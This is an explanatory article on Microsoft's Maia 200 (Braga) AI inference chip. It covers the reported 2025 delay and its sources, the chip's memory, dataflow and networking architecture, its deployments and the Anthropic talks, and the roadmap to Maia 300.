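# Microsoft's Maia 200 (Braga) AI Chip and Its Delayed Launch

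## What is Maia 200, and why did it arrive in 2026 instead of 2025?

Maia 200 is an artificial intelligence (AI) accelerator, a chip built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI models quickly. Microsoft designed it to run AI models in its own data centres. The graphics processing units (GPUs) of NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, are also accelerators. Microsoft announced Maia 200 on 26 January 2026. Scott Guthrie, the company's cloud chief, wrote in the announcement post, *Maia 200*, that the first machines were in a data centre region near Des Moines, Iowa. The chip's codename inside Microsoft was Braga, and most reporting from 2025 uses that name. Maia 200 is the second chip in its line, after Maia 100 and before Maia 300. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026), Microsoft will expand the line to multi-gigawatt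 deployments from 2027.

Microsoft built Maia 200 for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output and makes different demands on hardware than training does. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being roughly a short word or part of one. For each new token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory and multiply them with the data for the text so far. The speed of inference therefore often depends on how fast the memory can deliver weights, and a chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory will sit idle much of the time.

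The weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. SRAM, a much smaller and faster memory on the processor die, holds the data the chip is currently working on. Engineers can also use fewer bits for each number. The formats FP4, FP8 and BF16 use 4, 8 and 16 bits per number, so a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes in BF16 and 50 in FP4. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster and leaves less data to move, but the numbers are less precise.

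Chipmakers state arithmetic speed in petaFLOPS, each a thousand trillion operations a second. Thermal design power (TDP) is the heat, in watts, that a chip's cooling must be able to remove. Large models do not fit on one accelerator, so a scale-up network of very fast links lets many accelerators work on one model together. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. Maia 200 uses N3, a "3-nanometre" node from the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC. The 3 is a label and does not correspond to any measured length on the chip. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) is Microsoft's own engineering account of how these parts fit together.

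### Why Microsoft makes its own chips

Microsoft's most obvious motive for designing its own chip is to save money. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts NVIDIA's gross margin at 75%, which means a buyer pays about four dollars for every dollar the hardware costs NVIDIA to produce. NVIDIA employees told The Information, a technology news site, that Microsoft was NVIDIA's largest customer by revenue in 2024. A company that designs its own accelerator keeps some of that margin, but not all of it, because it must pay its own engineers and suppliers and spread those costs over however many chips it manages to use.

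The other motive is to depend less on NVIDIA. When Microsoft showed its first accelerator in 2023, Fortune (2023) described NVIDIA's chips as increasingly scarce. A shortage can leave a cloud company without the accelerators it needs to sell AI services, however much it is willing to pay. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026), Maia 200 is the centrepiece of Microsoft's effort to run its services more efficiently and offer an alternative to NVIDIA hardware. Google and Amazon had started designing their own AI chips earlier. By mid-2025, Google had unveiled its seventh-generation Tensor Processing Unit and Amazon had unveiled Trainium3, while Microsoft had shown only one AI chip.

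A custom chip that is slower than the one on sale can still be worth building if each token costs less to produce on it. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, objects to all such projects. TechSpot's coverage of the delay quoted him as saying there is no point in building a custom chip that is worse than the one on sale. His objection has force, but he treats "better" as a single scale, and Microsoft defends Maia 200 on cost. Saurabh Dighe, the Microsoft vice president who co-wrote the architecture post, discussed the choice in a January 2026 episode of the Semi Doped podcast, *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200*. According to the episode's summary, he said Maia would look very different and run hotter if Microsoft had been chasing peak performance. The company optimised for the cost of inference, and it claims 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware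 already in its fleet.

Huang's point applies even more to a late chip. NVIDIA keeps releasing faster parts, so a custom design loses value each quarter it remains unfinished. A cost advantage over 2025 hardware may be gone by 2026. A delay of six months or more therefore threatened Microsoft's economic case for the chip.

### Maia 100, the chip that came first

Microsoft announced Maia 100, which it called its first in-house AI accelerator, in November 2023. TSMC made the chip on a 5-nanometre process. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said the company was already testing it with many of its AI services, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, and would roll it out across its fleet, first for its own work and later for customers. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT and Microsoft's closest AI partner, said the two companies had worked together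 to refine the chip and test it with OpenAI's models.

Microsoft seems hardly to have rolled out Maia 100. The fullest public version of The Information's reporting on this is in BeBeez's *Microsoft delays production of Maia 100 AI chip to 2026* (2025), a repost of an article by the trade publication DCD. (The headline names the wrong chip; the article is about Braga.) According to the article, Maia 100 powered none of Microsoft's AI services because Microsoft had designed it for image processing, and the company used it only internally, for staff training. The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell*, which draws on the same report, dates the chip's development to 2019 and describes its use as internal testing. The two articles describe the internal use differently, but they agree that no paying user's request depended on the chip.

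None of this contradicts what Nadella said in 2023, since Microsoft could test the chip with Copilot without using it to run Copilot. The explanation is also technically reasonable. A design from before the boom in generative AI would not have put memory first, and Maia 100 could read from its HBM at about 1.8 terabytes a second, roughly a quarter of the rate Microsoft gives for Maia 200. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues also concluded in November 2025 that Microsoft neither made Maia 100 in high volume nor used it for production work, and that the chip lacked the memory bandwidth inference needs. They considered this normal for a first attempt, since a custom chip programme usually takes several generations to replace many of the chips a company buys. Their analysis came out months after The Information's report, so it may not be fully independent of it. Microsoft's side gives a similar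 account of the design, though not of the usage. Semi Doped's summary of the Dighe interview calls Maia 100 a "pre-GPT accelerator" and Maia 200 "post-GPT".

Braga mattered more than a second product normally would because it was the first Maia chip with a realistic chance of doing Microsoft's everyday AI work.

### How Braga fell behind

Microsoft settled on inference as the new chip's purpose in 2022 and 2023, according to the podcast's summary. BeBeez, citing The Information, reports that the company was then planning three inference chips, with Braga due in data centres in 2025 and successors in 2026 and 2027. Microsoft had also planned a separate training chip but reportedly cancelled it in early 2024. The secondary accounts give no reason for the cancellation, which left Microsoft dependent on other companies' hardware for training its models, regardless of how Braga turned out.

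On 27 June 2025, Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu reported in The Information's *Microsoft's AI Chip Effort Falls Behind* that the design work was taking much longer than Microsoft had expected. According to Deborah Sophia's summary for Reuters the same day, three people involved in the effort had told The Information that mass production would slip by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. Microsoft had hoped to have the chip in its data centres before the end of 2025. Unanticipated design changes, staffing constraints and high turnover caused the delay.

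A change to a chip's design can delay it by months because engineers may have to repeat earlier work. They first describe the chip in code and simulate it repeatedly to find faults. At some point they freeze the design, after which they add no features and only correct and lay out what is there. They then send the finished layout to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out, and the first physical chips, called "first silicon", come back some months later. Faults found before tape-out take engineering time to fix, but a serious one found afterward can mean manufacturing the chip again. A new feature added late in this sequence sends the team back to simulation with less time left, and it can introduce faults in parts of the chip that had already passed their tests.

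According to secondary accounts, OpenAI asked for additional features in Braga, Microsoft added them, and the chip became unstable in simulation. BeBeez reports that this set the project back by several months. TechSpot places the request late in development and The Decoder describes last-minute requests, while BeBeez gives no date. Nobody has publicly named the features or explained what "unstable" meant in engineering terms.

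OpenAI's influence is easy to understand. Altman had spoken of refining the first Maia chip with Microsoft, and OpenAI's models were the obvious work for the second. When Microsoft announced Maia 200, it named OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among the models the chip would serve. A chip that ran OpenAI's newest models badly would have been of little use to Microsoft. Refusing the features could have been the worse mistake, but the public record does not settle the matter. By June 2025 OpenAI was also developing its own accelerator with the chip company Broadcom.

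Management reportedly made matters worse by refusing to move the deadline despite the instability. According to The Decoder, executives insisted on the original date for the design freeze. The pressure drove people out, and some chip design teams lost as many as a fifth of their members. That figure is a maximum for the worst-hit teams, not a rate for the whole chip organisation, and some retellings do not make this clear. Losing a fifth of a team during debugging is still serious, because those who leave take their knowledge of why the design is as it is, and those who remain have to train the replacements.

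Executives may have held to the deadline until the project had plainly missed it, as happens in many late engineering projects. That would explain how an immovable deadline slipped by six months, but the accounts do not give the sequence of events or divide the delay among its causes. The OpenAI features accounted for "several months" of a delay of "at least six", which would make them a large part of the problem, perhaps the largest. The departures would then have slowed the repair.

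The Information's sources also expected Braga to fall well short of Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that came out in late 2024, and thought Microsoft was unlikely to come close to NVIDIA before Maia 300. The comparison with NVIDIA's chips covers how Maia 200 actually measures up against Blackwell.

A few days later, The Information published a second report, which Investing.com summarised on 2 July in *Microsoft adjusts AI chip roadmap, scales back designs through 2028* (2025). According to the report, executives had told the chip staff at a meeting the week before that Microsoft would pursue less ambitious designs through 2028. Zafar writes in *Microsoft’s In-House AI Chip Delayed As Firm Worried About Losing To NVIDIA* that the company feared Braga's delay would spread to later chips and leave them uncompetitive as well.

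### How far to trust the account

Almost everything public about the causes of the delay comes from one article citing three unnamed people. Reuters, DCD, The Decoder and TechSpot all repeated its account, and Killian's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* did so again at the launch seven months later. None of them adds its own source for the causes, so all this coverage counts as one piece of evidence.

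The Information also keeps most of the article behind a paywall. The free opening covers Microsoft's wish to depend less on NVIDIA, the slow design work and the risk that the chips would be less competitive by the time they reached mass production. Sophia's public summary gives the length of the delay and its three general causes. The more specific details (the features OpenAI requested, the failed simulations, the deadline, the loss of a fifth of the staff on some teams, the cancelled training chip) come only from paraphrases in the trade press, which differ slightly.

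The reasons for the delay are also less certain than the delay itself. The sources were people involved in the chip effort, who would know the production date but might see only some of the reasons for missing it. Their account could still be true, but if they were engineers, they had an interest in blaming a demanding partner and stubborn executives rather than the engineering.

The evidence for the delay itself is stronger. The Information predicted mass production in 2026, and Microsoft's announcement of the chip in January 2026 is decent confirmation. The 2025 target is known from The Information's reporting on Microsoft's internal roadmap, so the announcement alone doesn't prove that the chip was late. But the target is probably right, because otherwise The Information's sources would have been wrong about the plan in two separate reports within a week, the second about a staff meeting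 that many people attended.

Microsoft declined to comment to The Information on its report of a delay, according to BeBeez, and did not immediately respond to Reuters. Neither the January announcement nor the architecture post mentions a delay, and Microsoft does not appear to have discussed one in public since. The Information repeated the claim in May 2026, writing in an article about talks between Microsoft and the AI developer Anthropic that the chip effort "ran into delays last year".

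In January 2026, Microsoft made a claim about speed that seems at first to conflict with the reports of a delay. Guthrie wrote that AI models were running on Maia 200 within days of the first packaged chips arriving, and that the time from first silicon to the first rack in a data centre was less than half that of comparable AI infrastructure programmes. Microsoft credited this to simulating the computing and communication patterns of large language models, and testing the network and liquid cooling, before any chip existed.

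The claim is hard to check, because Microsoft gave no number of months and did not name the comparable programmes. Even if it is true, it covers only the time after the first chips came back from the factory. The reported trouble came earlier, in simulation, and a project can lose half a year in design and then move quickly. The simulation work that Microsoft praises and the instability that the sources described may even be part of the same process, since engineers simulate a chip to find such faults while they are still easy to fix.

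Knowing when Microsoft finished the design would help separate the two phases, but the evidence for that date is poor. GuruFocus' *Microsoft Recalibrates Its AI Chip Roadmap*, an investor site's summary of the second report, states that Microsoft finished the Braga design "last month", six months late, which apparently means June 2025. The same summary treats Braga and Maia 200 as two different chips, so it deserves little weight. If the date is right, Microsoft went from a finished design to working racks in Iowa in about seven months, including the wait for TSMC to make the first chips. That would be quick, and it would mean the entire reported delay occurred in the design phase.

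## How is Maia 200 built, and how does it run a model?

Maia 200 is a single large piece of silicon that shares a package with six stacks of HBM3e, the fifth generation of high-bandwidth memory. The figures in the table are Microsoft's, and the speeds are theoretical peaks.

| Specification | Microsoft's figure |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC N3 (3-nanometre class) |
| Transistors | over 140 billion |
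| Peak arithmetic in FP4 | 10.1 petaFLOPS |
| Peak arithmetic in FP8 | about 5 petaFLOPS |
| Peak arithmetic in BF16 | about 1.27 petaFLOPS |
| HBM3e | 216 GB, at 7 terabytes a second |
| SRAM on the die | 272 MB |
| Thermal design power | 750 W |
| Network bandwidth | 2.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions |

Microsoft's launch post and its August 2026 engineering paper both give Maia 200's TDP as 750 W. *Microsoft Azure*, an article on the German technology news site heise, lists an estimated 880 W in a table it credits to Microsoft. heise notes that the power figure may or may not include the memory and network ports, which could explain the gap.

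heise also specifies N3P, a variant of the 3-nanometre process, as does NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200 Inference Accelerator*, an analyst note. Dighe and Levin write only N3. Little depends on who is right. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm update* (2025) puts N3P's gain over the previous variant, N3E, at 5% more speed or 5–10% less power, with 4% more transistors in the same area.

Outside estimates of the core count and clock speed were much further off. NAND Research estimated 96 cores, 88 of them usable, running at 3.1 GHz. The August paper describes four clusters of nine or ten cores running at about 2 GHz, and Microsoft calls each core a tile. Microsoft had already published the total arithmetic rate, but many combinations of core count, core size and clock speed produce the same total. The chip in the paper's tests had 36 working tiles at 2 GHz. That gives a BF16 peak of 1.18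 petaFLOPS, 7% below the advertised 1.27, so the advertised rate needs more tiles or a slightly faster clock.

### Manufacturing and suppliers

Compared with N5, the process used for Maia 100, N3E offers about 20% more speed, over 30% lower power and about 1.6 times as much logic in the same area, according to TSMC. A designer can't get the full speed gain and the full power saving at once.

The new process, N3, shrank arithmetic units a lot but on-chip memory very little. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* reports that an SRAM cell on N3 is only about 5% smaller than on N5. Microsoft cut the SRAM to 272 MB in Maia 200. NAND Research puts Maia 100's total at about 500 MB and warns that the reduction may create bottlenecks for some kinds of work. Microsoft reports in the August paper that memory takes up less than 20% of the die.

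The die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which is about 858 square millimetres. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report from an annual chip conference, gives the die's area as 820 square millimetres. The August paper gives dimensions of 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, which may describe the limit rather than the die.

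A die that large often has a manufacturing defect, and a single defect could make the whole chip useless. Maia 200 therefore has spare tiles and spare SRAM, according to Dighe and Levin. Microsoft can switch off a damaged part and use the rest, which raises the yield (the share of chips good enough to install). Microsoft has not said how many tiles are spares. Clusters of "nine or ten" tiles would fit a design with ten per cluster, one of which may be faulty.

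Designing the chip frees Microsoft from NVIDIA's margin, but Microsoft still depends on companies that also supply NVIDIA. TSMC makes the die, and Microsoft uses TSMC's CoWoS-S method to mount the processor and its memory side by side on a slab of silicon. The Korea Times' *SK hynix becomes sole supplier of HBM for Microsoft AI chips* (2026), citing unnamed sources, names the South Korean company as the only supplier of Maia 200's HBM3e memory. Microsoft did not identify its supplier at the launch. Two months later, SK hynix's chief executive was due to meet Scott Guthrie in Seoul to discuss supply, according to Wang, in *SK Hynix CEO expected to meet Microsoft executive on memory supply*. If SK hynix is the only supplier, a shortage there would limit how many Maia chips Microsoft can build. According to heise, industry insiders assume Microsoft also pays the chip company Marvell as a development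 partner.

### How data moves through the chip

Each tile contains a tensor unit and a vector processor. The tensor unit multiplies matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a language model. The vector processor does the remaining calculations, such as the functions a model applies between multiplications. Each tile has its own SRAM, and the tiles in a cluster also share a block of cluster SRAM.

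The weights used in the multiplication for one layer of a model start in HBM. Direct memory access (DMA) engines, circuits that only copy data, move a block of the weights into cluster SRAM. If several clusters need the same block, the chip can read it from HBM once and send copies to all of them. Other DMA engines then copy smaller pieces from cluster SRAM into the SRAM of individual tiles. A circuit called the reshaper can convert the weights to another number format on the way, so they can stay in a compact format until the tensor unit needs them.

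In each clock cycle the tensor unit multiplies a 32-by-64 block of FP4 numbers by another block of the same size, which takes 65,536 multiplications, each with an addition. The vector processor can work on the result in tile SRAM without first moving it to HBM.

Keeping data in the on-die SRAM saves a lot of time. *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon*, a sponsored analyst paper (Shrout, 2026), lists the SRAM's bandwidth as 80 terabytes a second, about 11 times that of the HBM. But the SRAM's 272 MB can fit only a tiny fraction of a large model, so it mostly holds intermediate results and the weights currently in use.

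Maia 200 relies on software to place data in its fast memory. Most processors instead use caches, in which the hardware automatically keeps copies of recently used data. xpu.pub's *Microsoft Maia 200 Beats Blackwell’s Efficiency* (2026) describes Maia 200's approach as typical of AI chips and signal processors, whose programmers prefer explicit control. It suits language models because the order of the multiplications and the sizes of the matrices are mostly known before the model runs, so a compiler can plan the copying in advance. Microsoft's paper gives the overhead of a cache's extra circuitry as 30–35% in area and energy. Leaving it out saves silicon but makes more work for programmers and compilers.

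At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Microsoft explained how the chip copies data and calculates at the same time. The design separates a control path from a data path. The control path consists of small processors that run C or C++ programs, some in each tile, some in each cluster and some for the whole chip. They put instructions into hardware queues, usually slightly before the instructions are due. In the data path, DMA engines, tensor units and vector processors work through the queues.

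Hardware counters called semaphores synchronize the engines. An instruction can wait for up to two semaphores before it starts, and it can signal up to two when it finishes. For example, when a DMA engine has copied block A into tile SRAM, it signals a semaphore, and the tensor unit, whose next instruction was waiting for that signal, starts multiplying. Meanwhile, the DMA engine copies block B into another part of the SRAM. When the tensor unit has finished with block A, it signals a second semaphore to mark the space as free. The control processors do not have to intervene. Tile SRAM can hold enough data for more than 700 cycles of multiplication, so a short delay in copying need not stop the tensor unit.

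Mixture-of-experts models are harder to plan for because they send each token through only a few of their parts, and the choice of parts depends on the token. The vector processor works out the choice and passes it to the control processor, which starts copy operations that the program has prepared beforehand. This takes only a few cycles because both processors are in the same tile.

Microsoft's tests support Maia 200's design for work limited by arithmetic speed. The company timed 6,143 matrix multiplications of sizes relevant to inference, and where arithmetic was the limit, the chip reached up to 99.7% of its peak arithmetic rate in BF16 and 96% in FP8. Where memory was the limit, the best results were 51% and 56% of peak bandwidth. ServeTheHome's description of the chip as getting very close to its theoretical maximum therefore applies only to the multiplications limited by arithmetic.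 Microsoft attributes the weaker results to the small matrices involved, so large models may do better. The tests did not cover FP4, so the headline FP4 rate remains a calculated peak.

### Why memory matters as much as petaFLOPS

A worked example shows what these rates mean for a user. Take a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, with 200 billion weights in FP4. Each weight takes half a byte, so the model occupies 100 GB and fits on one chip. To produce a token, the chip has to read all 100 GB once:

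100 GB ÷ 7 TB/s ≈ 14 milliseconds

One user can therefore get at most 70 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Each byte holds two weights, and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs four operations for every byte it reads. It could perform about 1,450 in the time it takes to read that byte (10.1 petaFLOPS ÷ 7 TB/s), so serving a single user would use less than 0.3% of its peak arithmetic.

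A cloud service avoids this waste by answering many users in a batch, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. Arithmetic becomes the limit only when the batch reaches about 360 users (1,450 ÷ 4). Up to that size, adding users barely slows anyone down. At 360 users, the chip would produce about 25,000 tokens a second in total. The threshold is the same in FP8, because the chip has twice as many bytes to read and half the arithmetic speed.

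The example assumes peak rates and ignores the attention cache, which stores data about the text so far so that the chip does not have to recalculate it. Each user has a separate cache, so batching does not reduce the amount of cache data the chip reads per user. In Microsoft's August paper, a conversation of 16,384 tokens with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, needs a cache of about 940 MB. A model with 200 billion weights would usually need more. Even at 940 MB each, the 116 GB left after the weights would hold the caches of only about 120 users, a third of the number needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. The chip would then have to read its entire 216 GB for every token, which takes 31 milliseconds. Microsoft gives 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as an example of what a service has to deliver. Long conversations therefore fill the chip's memory well before they use its full arithmetic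 capacity, though shorter conversations and more compact caches would allow larger batches.

Arithmetic speed matters more before the first output token appears, because the chip processes the prompt's tokens together and can use a single read of the weights for thousands of them. A 10,000-token prompt takes about 4,000 trillion operations in the 200-billion-weight model, or 0.4 seconds at the peak FP4 rate, and faster memory would hardly shorten that. Microsoft can set the clock speeds of the arithmetic and the memory separately, so a chip that mainly generates tokens can run its arithmetic more slowly and keep its memory at full speed.

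### Linking up to 6,144 chips

Spreading a model over several chips also shortens the wait. If four chips each hold a quarter of the 200-billion-weight model, they can read their shares in under 4 milliseconds. But they have to exchange partial results as they work through the layers, and slow links would use up the time saved.

Each Maia 200 has 28 Ethernet ports built into the die. Each port carries 400 gigabits a second, for a total of 1.4 terabytes a second in each direction. Microsoft mounts four chips on a tray and uses 20 of each chip's ports to connect it directly to the other three. xpu.pub notes that connecting the chips without switches reduces cost, power and delay. The other eight ports lead to ordinary Ethernet switches. NAND Research had estimated a different split, with only nine of 56 lanes serving the direct links.

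A rack holds twelve trays, or 48 chips, and a second tier of switches can join 128 racks, for a maximum of 6,144 chips. Bandwidth falls with distance. A chip can send about 1,000 gigabytes a second over its direct links and 400 through the switches in its rack. Those switches have three times as much capacity towards the chips as towards other racks, so if every chip sends data to other racks at once, each gets only about 133. The design therefore keeps the heaviest traffic, such as the partial results of a multiplication split across chips, within a tray.

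Microsoft runs its own protocol, the AI Transport Layer, over this network. The protocol spreads the packets of one message over many paths, accepts them in any order and resends only the lost ones. The receiving chip sends the memory address where the data should go, and the sending chip writes directly to it. Both chips use semaphores to mark the end of the transfer, so a programmer can treat a copy to another chip much like a copy within one. Since the packets are standard Ethernet, Microsoft can buy switches and cables from several suppliers. Microsoft says the network accounts for less than 20% of the system's cost.

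Microsoft reached 94% of the theoretical bandwidth in a test on eight chips in two trays, where every chip collected data from all the others. This result is a poor guide to how well thousands of chips would perform together, and Shrout lists efficiency at realistic cluster sizes among the things that cannot be determined from peak specifications. Microsoft says it has deployed configurations smaller than the maximum.

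### Programming the chip

Developers can start from PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, and use Microsoft's library of routines tuned for Maia. If they need a routine the library lacks, they can write it in Triton, a language for programming accelerators, and Microsoft's compiler translates it for the chip. For the most demanding routines, Microsoft offers NPL, its Nested Parallel Language, which lets programmers control where data sits in SRAM and when it moves. The August paper calls the language NEPAL. Developers can also test their code on a simulator, without a chip.

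According to ServeTheHome's report of the Hot Chips talk, routines perform best only when tuned for Maia 200. NAND Research warns that customers who optimise for the chip's SRAM and network may have to redo much of that work if they move to other hardware, especially if they have used Microsoft's own programming interfaces rather than standard PyTorch.

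## Where is Maia 200 used, and which chips follow it?

Microsoft installed its first Maia 200 machines in Iowa in January 2026. Its US West 3 data centre region near Phoenix, Arizona, was next, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200, its 'powerhouse' accelerator*. In April, Nadella told investors that deployments were under way in both states (Quartz, 2026). The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026), a news agency report on Microsoft's 12 October announcements, reports that the chip was also running in Europe and Australia by October.

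Maia 200's presence on three continents could involve relatively few chips, since one rack of 48 is enough to add a region to the list. Microsoft does not appear to have published how many it has installed. Peddie (2026) points out in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* that the company also hasn't said what share of its AI work the Maia line will carry, whether measured in requests, computing power or money.

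### The work Maia 200 does

Maia 200's most prominent use is running Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. It also runs OpenAI's models, leading open-source models and the MAI models from Microsoft's in-house AI team. This is an advance on Maia 100, which reportedly never served a paying user.

Neither the news agency's report nor *Microsoft's Maia 300 AI Chip Aims To Make AI Cheaper And Faster* (Chiappetta, 2026) gives a figure for how much of Copilot runs on the chip. Chiappetta describes the Copilot workloads as "limited", but the news agency's report does not include that qualification.

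The accounts also differ on Foundry, the service businesses use to build on AI models. In January, TechRadar reported that Microsoft was already using Maia 200 for Foundry. In October, Peddie said Foundry and GitHub Copilot were due to follow by the end of 2026. Both could be right if the early Foundry use was a trial or covered only a few models.

In January, TechRadar expected Maia 200 to become more widely available to customers "soon," but in late May Microsoft was still not offering it through Azure, its cloud platform, according to Quartz. Microsoft named no outside customers in October.

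An outside customer would be a harder test of the chip than Copilot. When Copilot runs on Maia, Microsoft picks the hardware, its own engineers adapt the software, and the user sees the same model as before. A company that rents Maia servers has to adapt its own models, and it will do that only if the chips are cheap enough or it can't get others.

### The talks with Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, may be short enough of chips to try Microsoft's. On 21 May 2026 The Information reported that Anthropic was in talks to rent servers with Microsoft's chips, citing two people who had spoken to executives involved. A separate source later told CNBC that the companies had not finalised a deal. Techzine, summarising The Information's article, describes the talks as at an early stage.

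Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken publicly that month of "difficulties with compute". Demand for Claude and its programming tool, Claude Code, had outgrown the company's supply, and Anthropic was buying capacity from several suppliers. Quartz lists a ten-year agreement worth over $100 billion to use Amazon's Trainium chips, plans to use Google's Tensor Processing Units, and payments to SpaceX of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

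For Microsoft, the deal would bring Maia its first outside customer. Amazon and Google already supplied their own chips to Anthropic. Anthropic had also promised in November 2025 to spend $30 billion on Azure. Microsoft was reserving NVIDIA servers for Anthropic and building new clusters for it, according to Techzine. If some of that work moved to Maia, less of Anthropic's money would go to NVIDIA.

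Techzine adds that Anthropic expected to have a say in the design of the next Maia generation. Microsoft has reason to be careful about this, since OpenAI's requests for extra features reportedly helped delay Braga. In May 2026 it was probably too late to change much in a chip due in 2027, so Anthropic would more likely influence the generation after that.

No outcome of the talks had become public by early December 2026. In July, Anthropic agreed to deploy two gigawatts of chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in GPUs, and AMD pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Evertiq's *Anthropic to deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD Instinct MI450 chips* (2026). This is weak evidence that the Maia talks failed, because a company that buys from every supplier can sign with both AMD and Microsoft. It is slightly stronger evidence that Microsoft didn't mention Anthropic in October when it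 announced the largest expansion in Maia's history, since it would have had good reason to do so if Anthropic had signed.

### How the roadmap changed

According to The Information's sources, Microsoft originally planned to follow Braga with Braga-R in 2026 and Clea in 2027. It scaled that plan back in mid-2025, after Braga fell behind schedule. TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Eyes 2027 Interim AI Chip Amid In-House Design Delays* (2025), citing The Information, reports that Microsoft then planned an interim chip for 2027, probably called Maia 280, that would join two Braga chips, with performance between that of Braga and Braga-R.

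Joining two existing chips is a cautious way to make a faster one. The engineers already know that each half works, so most of the new risk is in the connection between them. But the combined chip needs about twice the silicon and power of the original, and it has any flaws the original had.

Executives reportedly believed the interim chip could still perform up to 30% better than NVIDIA's 2027 products, but TrendForce does not give the measure. The claim is hard to believe for raw speed, because the same sources expected Braga to fall well short of an NVIDIA chip from 2024, and doubling Braga would hardly put it ahead of one from 2027. It makes more sense as performance per watt or per dollar.

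Microsoft has never announced a Maia 280. The next chip it showed was Maia 300, which does not look like the product of a scaled-back plan. Microsoft may have dropped the interim chip once Braga worked, or it may have kept developing a more ambitious design alongside it. Public reports do not cover what happened.

Demerjian (2025) wrote on the chip news site SemiAccurate on 17 October 2025 that Intel's contract manufacturing business had a large AI client for its 18A or 18A-P process. 18A competes with TSMC's 2-nanometre process, and 18A-P is a faster variant. The headline does not name the client, but Tom's Hardware's *Intel Foundry secures contract to build Microsoft's Maia 2 next-gen AI processor* identifies it as Microsoft, citing SemiAccurate. TechSpot reported rumours that Microsoft would stay with Intel for the next few generations of the chip if the first went well.

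Microsoft and Intel had already said in early 2024 that Intel would build a custom Microsoft processor on 18A, without giving its purpose. An American manufacturer would also make Microsoft less dependent on TSMC, which was short of both chipmaking and packaging capacity. The report is weakest on which chip Intel would make. Tom's Hardware wrote that it could only speculate about which Maia processor it was, and its headline calls the chip "Maia 2". Design & Reuse's *Intel Foundry Reportedly Secures 18A Order from Microsoft for Maia 3 Accelerator* (2025) calls it Maia 3 and gives the codename Griffin, crediting Demerjian via a post on X.

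A year later Microsoft announced that TSMC would make Maia 300's computing parts. Intel may be making a different Maia chip, the companies may have changed their plans, or the report may have been wrong. The October coverage does not name the manufacturer of Maia 300's supporting dies, but nothing connects those dies to Intel.

### Which codename belongs to Maia 300?

None of the reported codenames can be matched to Maia 300 with confidence. In October 2025, Tom's Hardware tentatively suggested Clea, writing "Clea (Maia 300?)". The only evidence for the match is the date, since the original plan had Clea arriving in 2027, but that plan had changed by July 2025.

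The numbering gives some support to the idea that Maia 300 is Braga-R. If a chip between Braga and Braga-R was to be called Maia 280, Braga-R would presumably have had a higher number, most obviously 300. But the name Braga-R suggests a revision of Braga, while Microsoft describes Maia 300 as a redesign from the ground up. Griffin matches Maia 300's generation number but not its manufacturer. Maia 280 is the easiest to rule out, because it was to be a pair of Braga chips and Maia 300 is not.

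### Maia 300 as announced

Microsoft unveiled Maia 300 on 12 October 2026 and plans to start deploying it in production in 2027. The table compares its main specifications with those of Maia 200.

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing silicon | one die on TSMC's N3 | four chiplets on TSMC's N2P |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB of HBM3e | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 terabytes a second | 18 terabytes a second |
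| Chips per rack | 48 | 96 |
| Largest linked group | 6,144 chips | 12,288 chips |

N2P belongs to TSMC's 2-nanometre generation, and HBM4 is the successor to HBM3e. A chiplet is a small die that works as part of a larger chip. Maia 200's die was already near the maximum size, so a much bigger processor had to be made of several chiplets. *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator* (Deutscher, 2026) describes four compute chiplets and three supporting ones. One of these three manages power and monitors the chip's condition, and the other two move data in and out.

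Splitting the chip makes distance matter more, because a computing chiplet can reach a nearby memory stack faster than one at the far end of the package. Maia 200 already relied on software to place data, but the compiler now also has to keep data close to the chiplet that will use it.

Microsoft has also tried to reduce how much data has to move. Maia 300 can store numbers in fewer than three bits each and convert them in hardware before calculating. At three bits, a model with 200 billion weights would take 75 GB, compared with 100 GB in FP4. Microsoft's engineering post *Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) lists the benefits as larger models, longer contexts and more simultaneous sessions for the same power. Whether a model still answers well with weights that small depends on the model.

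Maia 200 keeps its heaviest traffic within a tray. In Maia 300, direct links join only pairs of chips within a tray, and six switch chips connect all 96 chips in the rack, so engineers can split a single multiplication across the whole rack. Optical switches join up to 128 racks, the same number as before, so the maximum group is larger only because each rack holds more chips.

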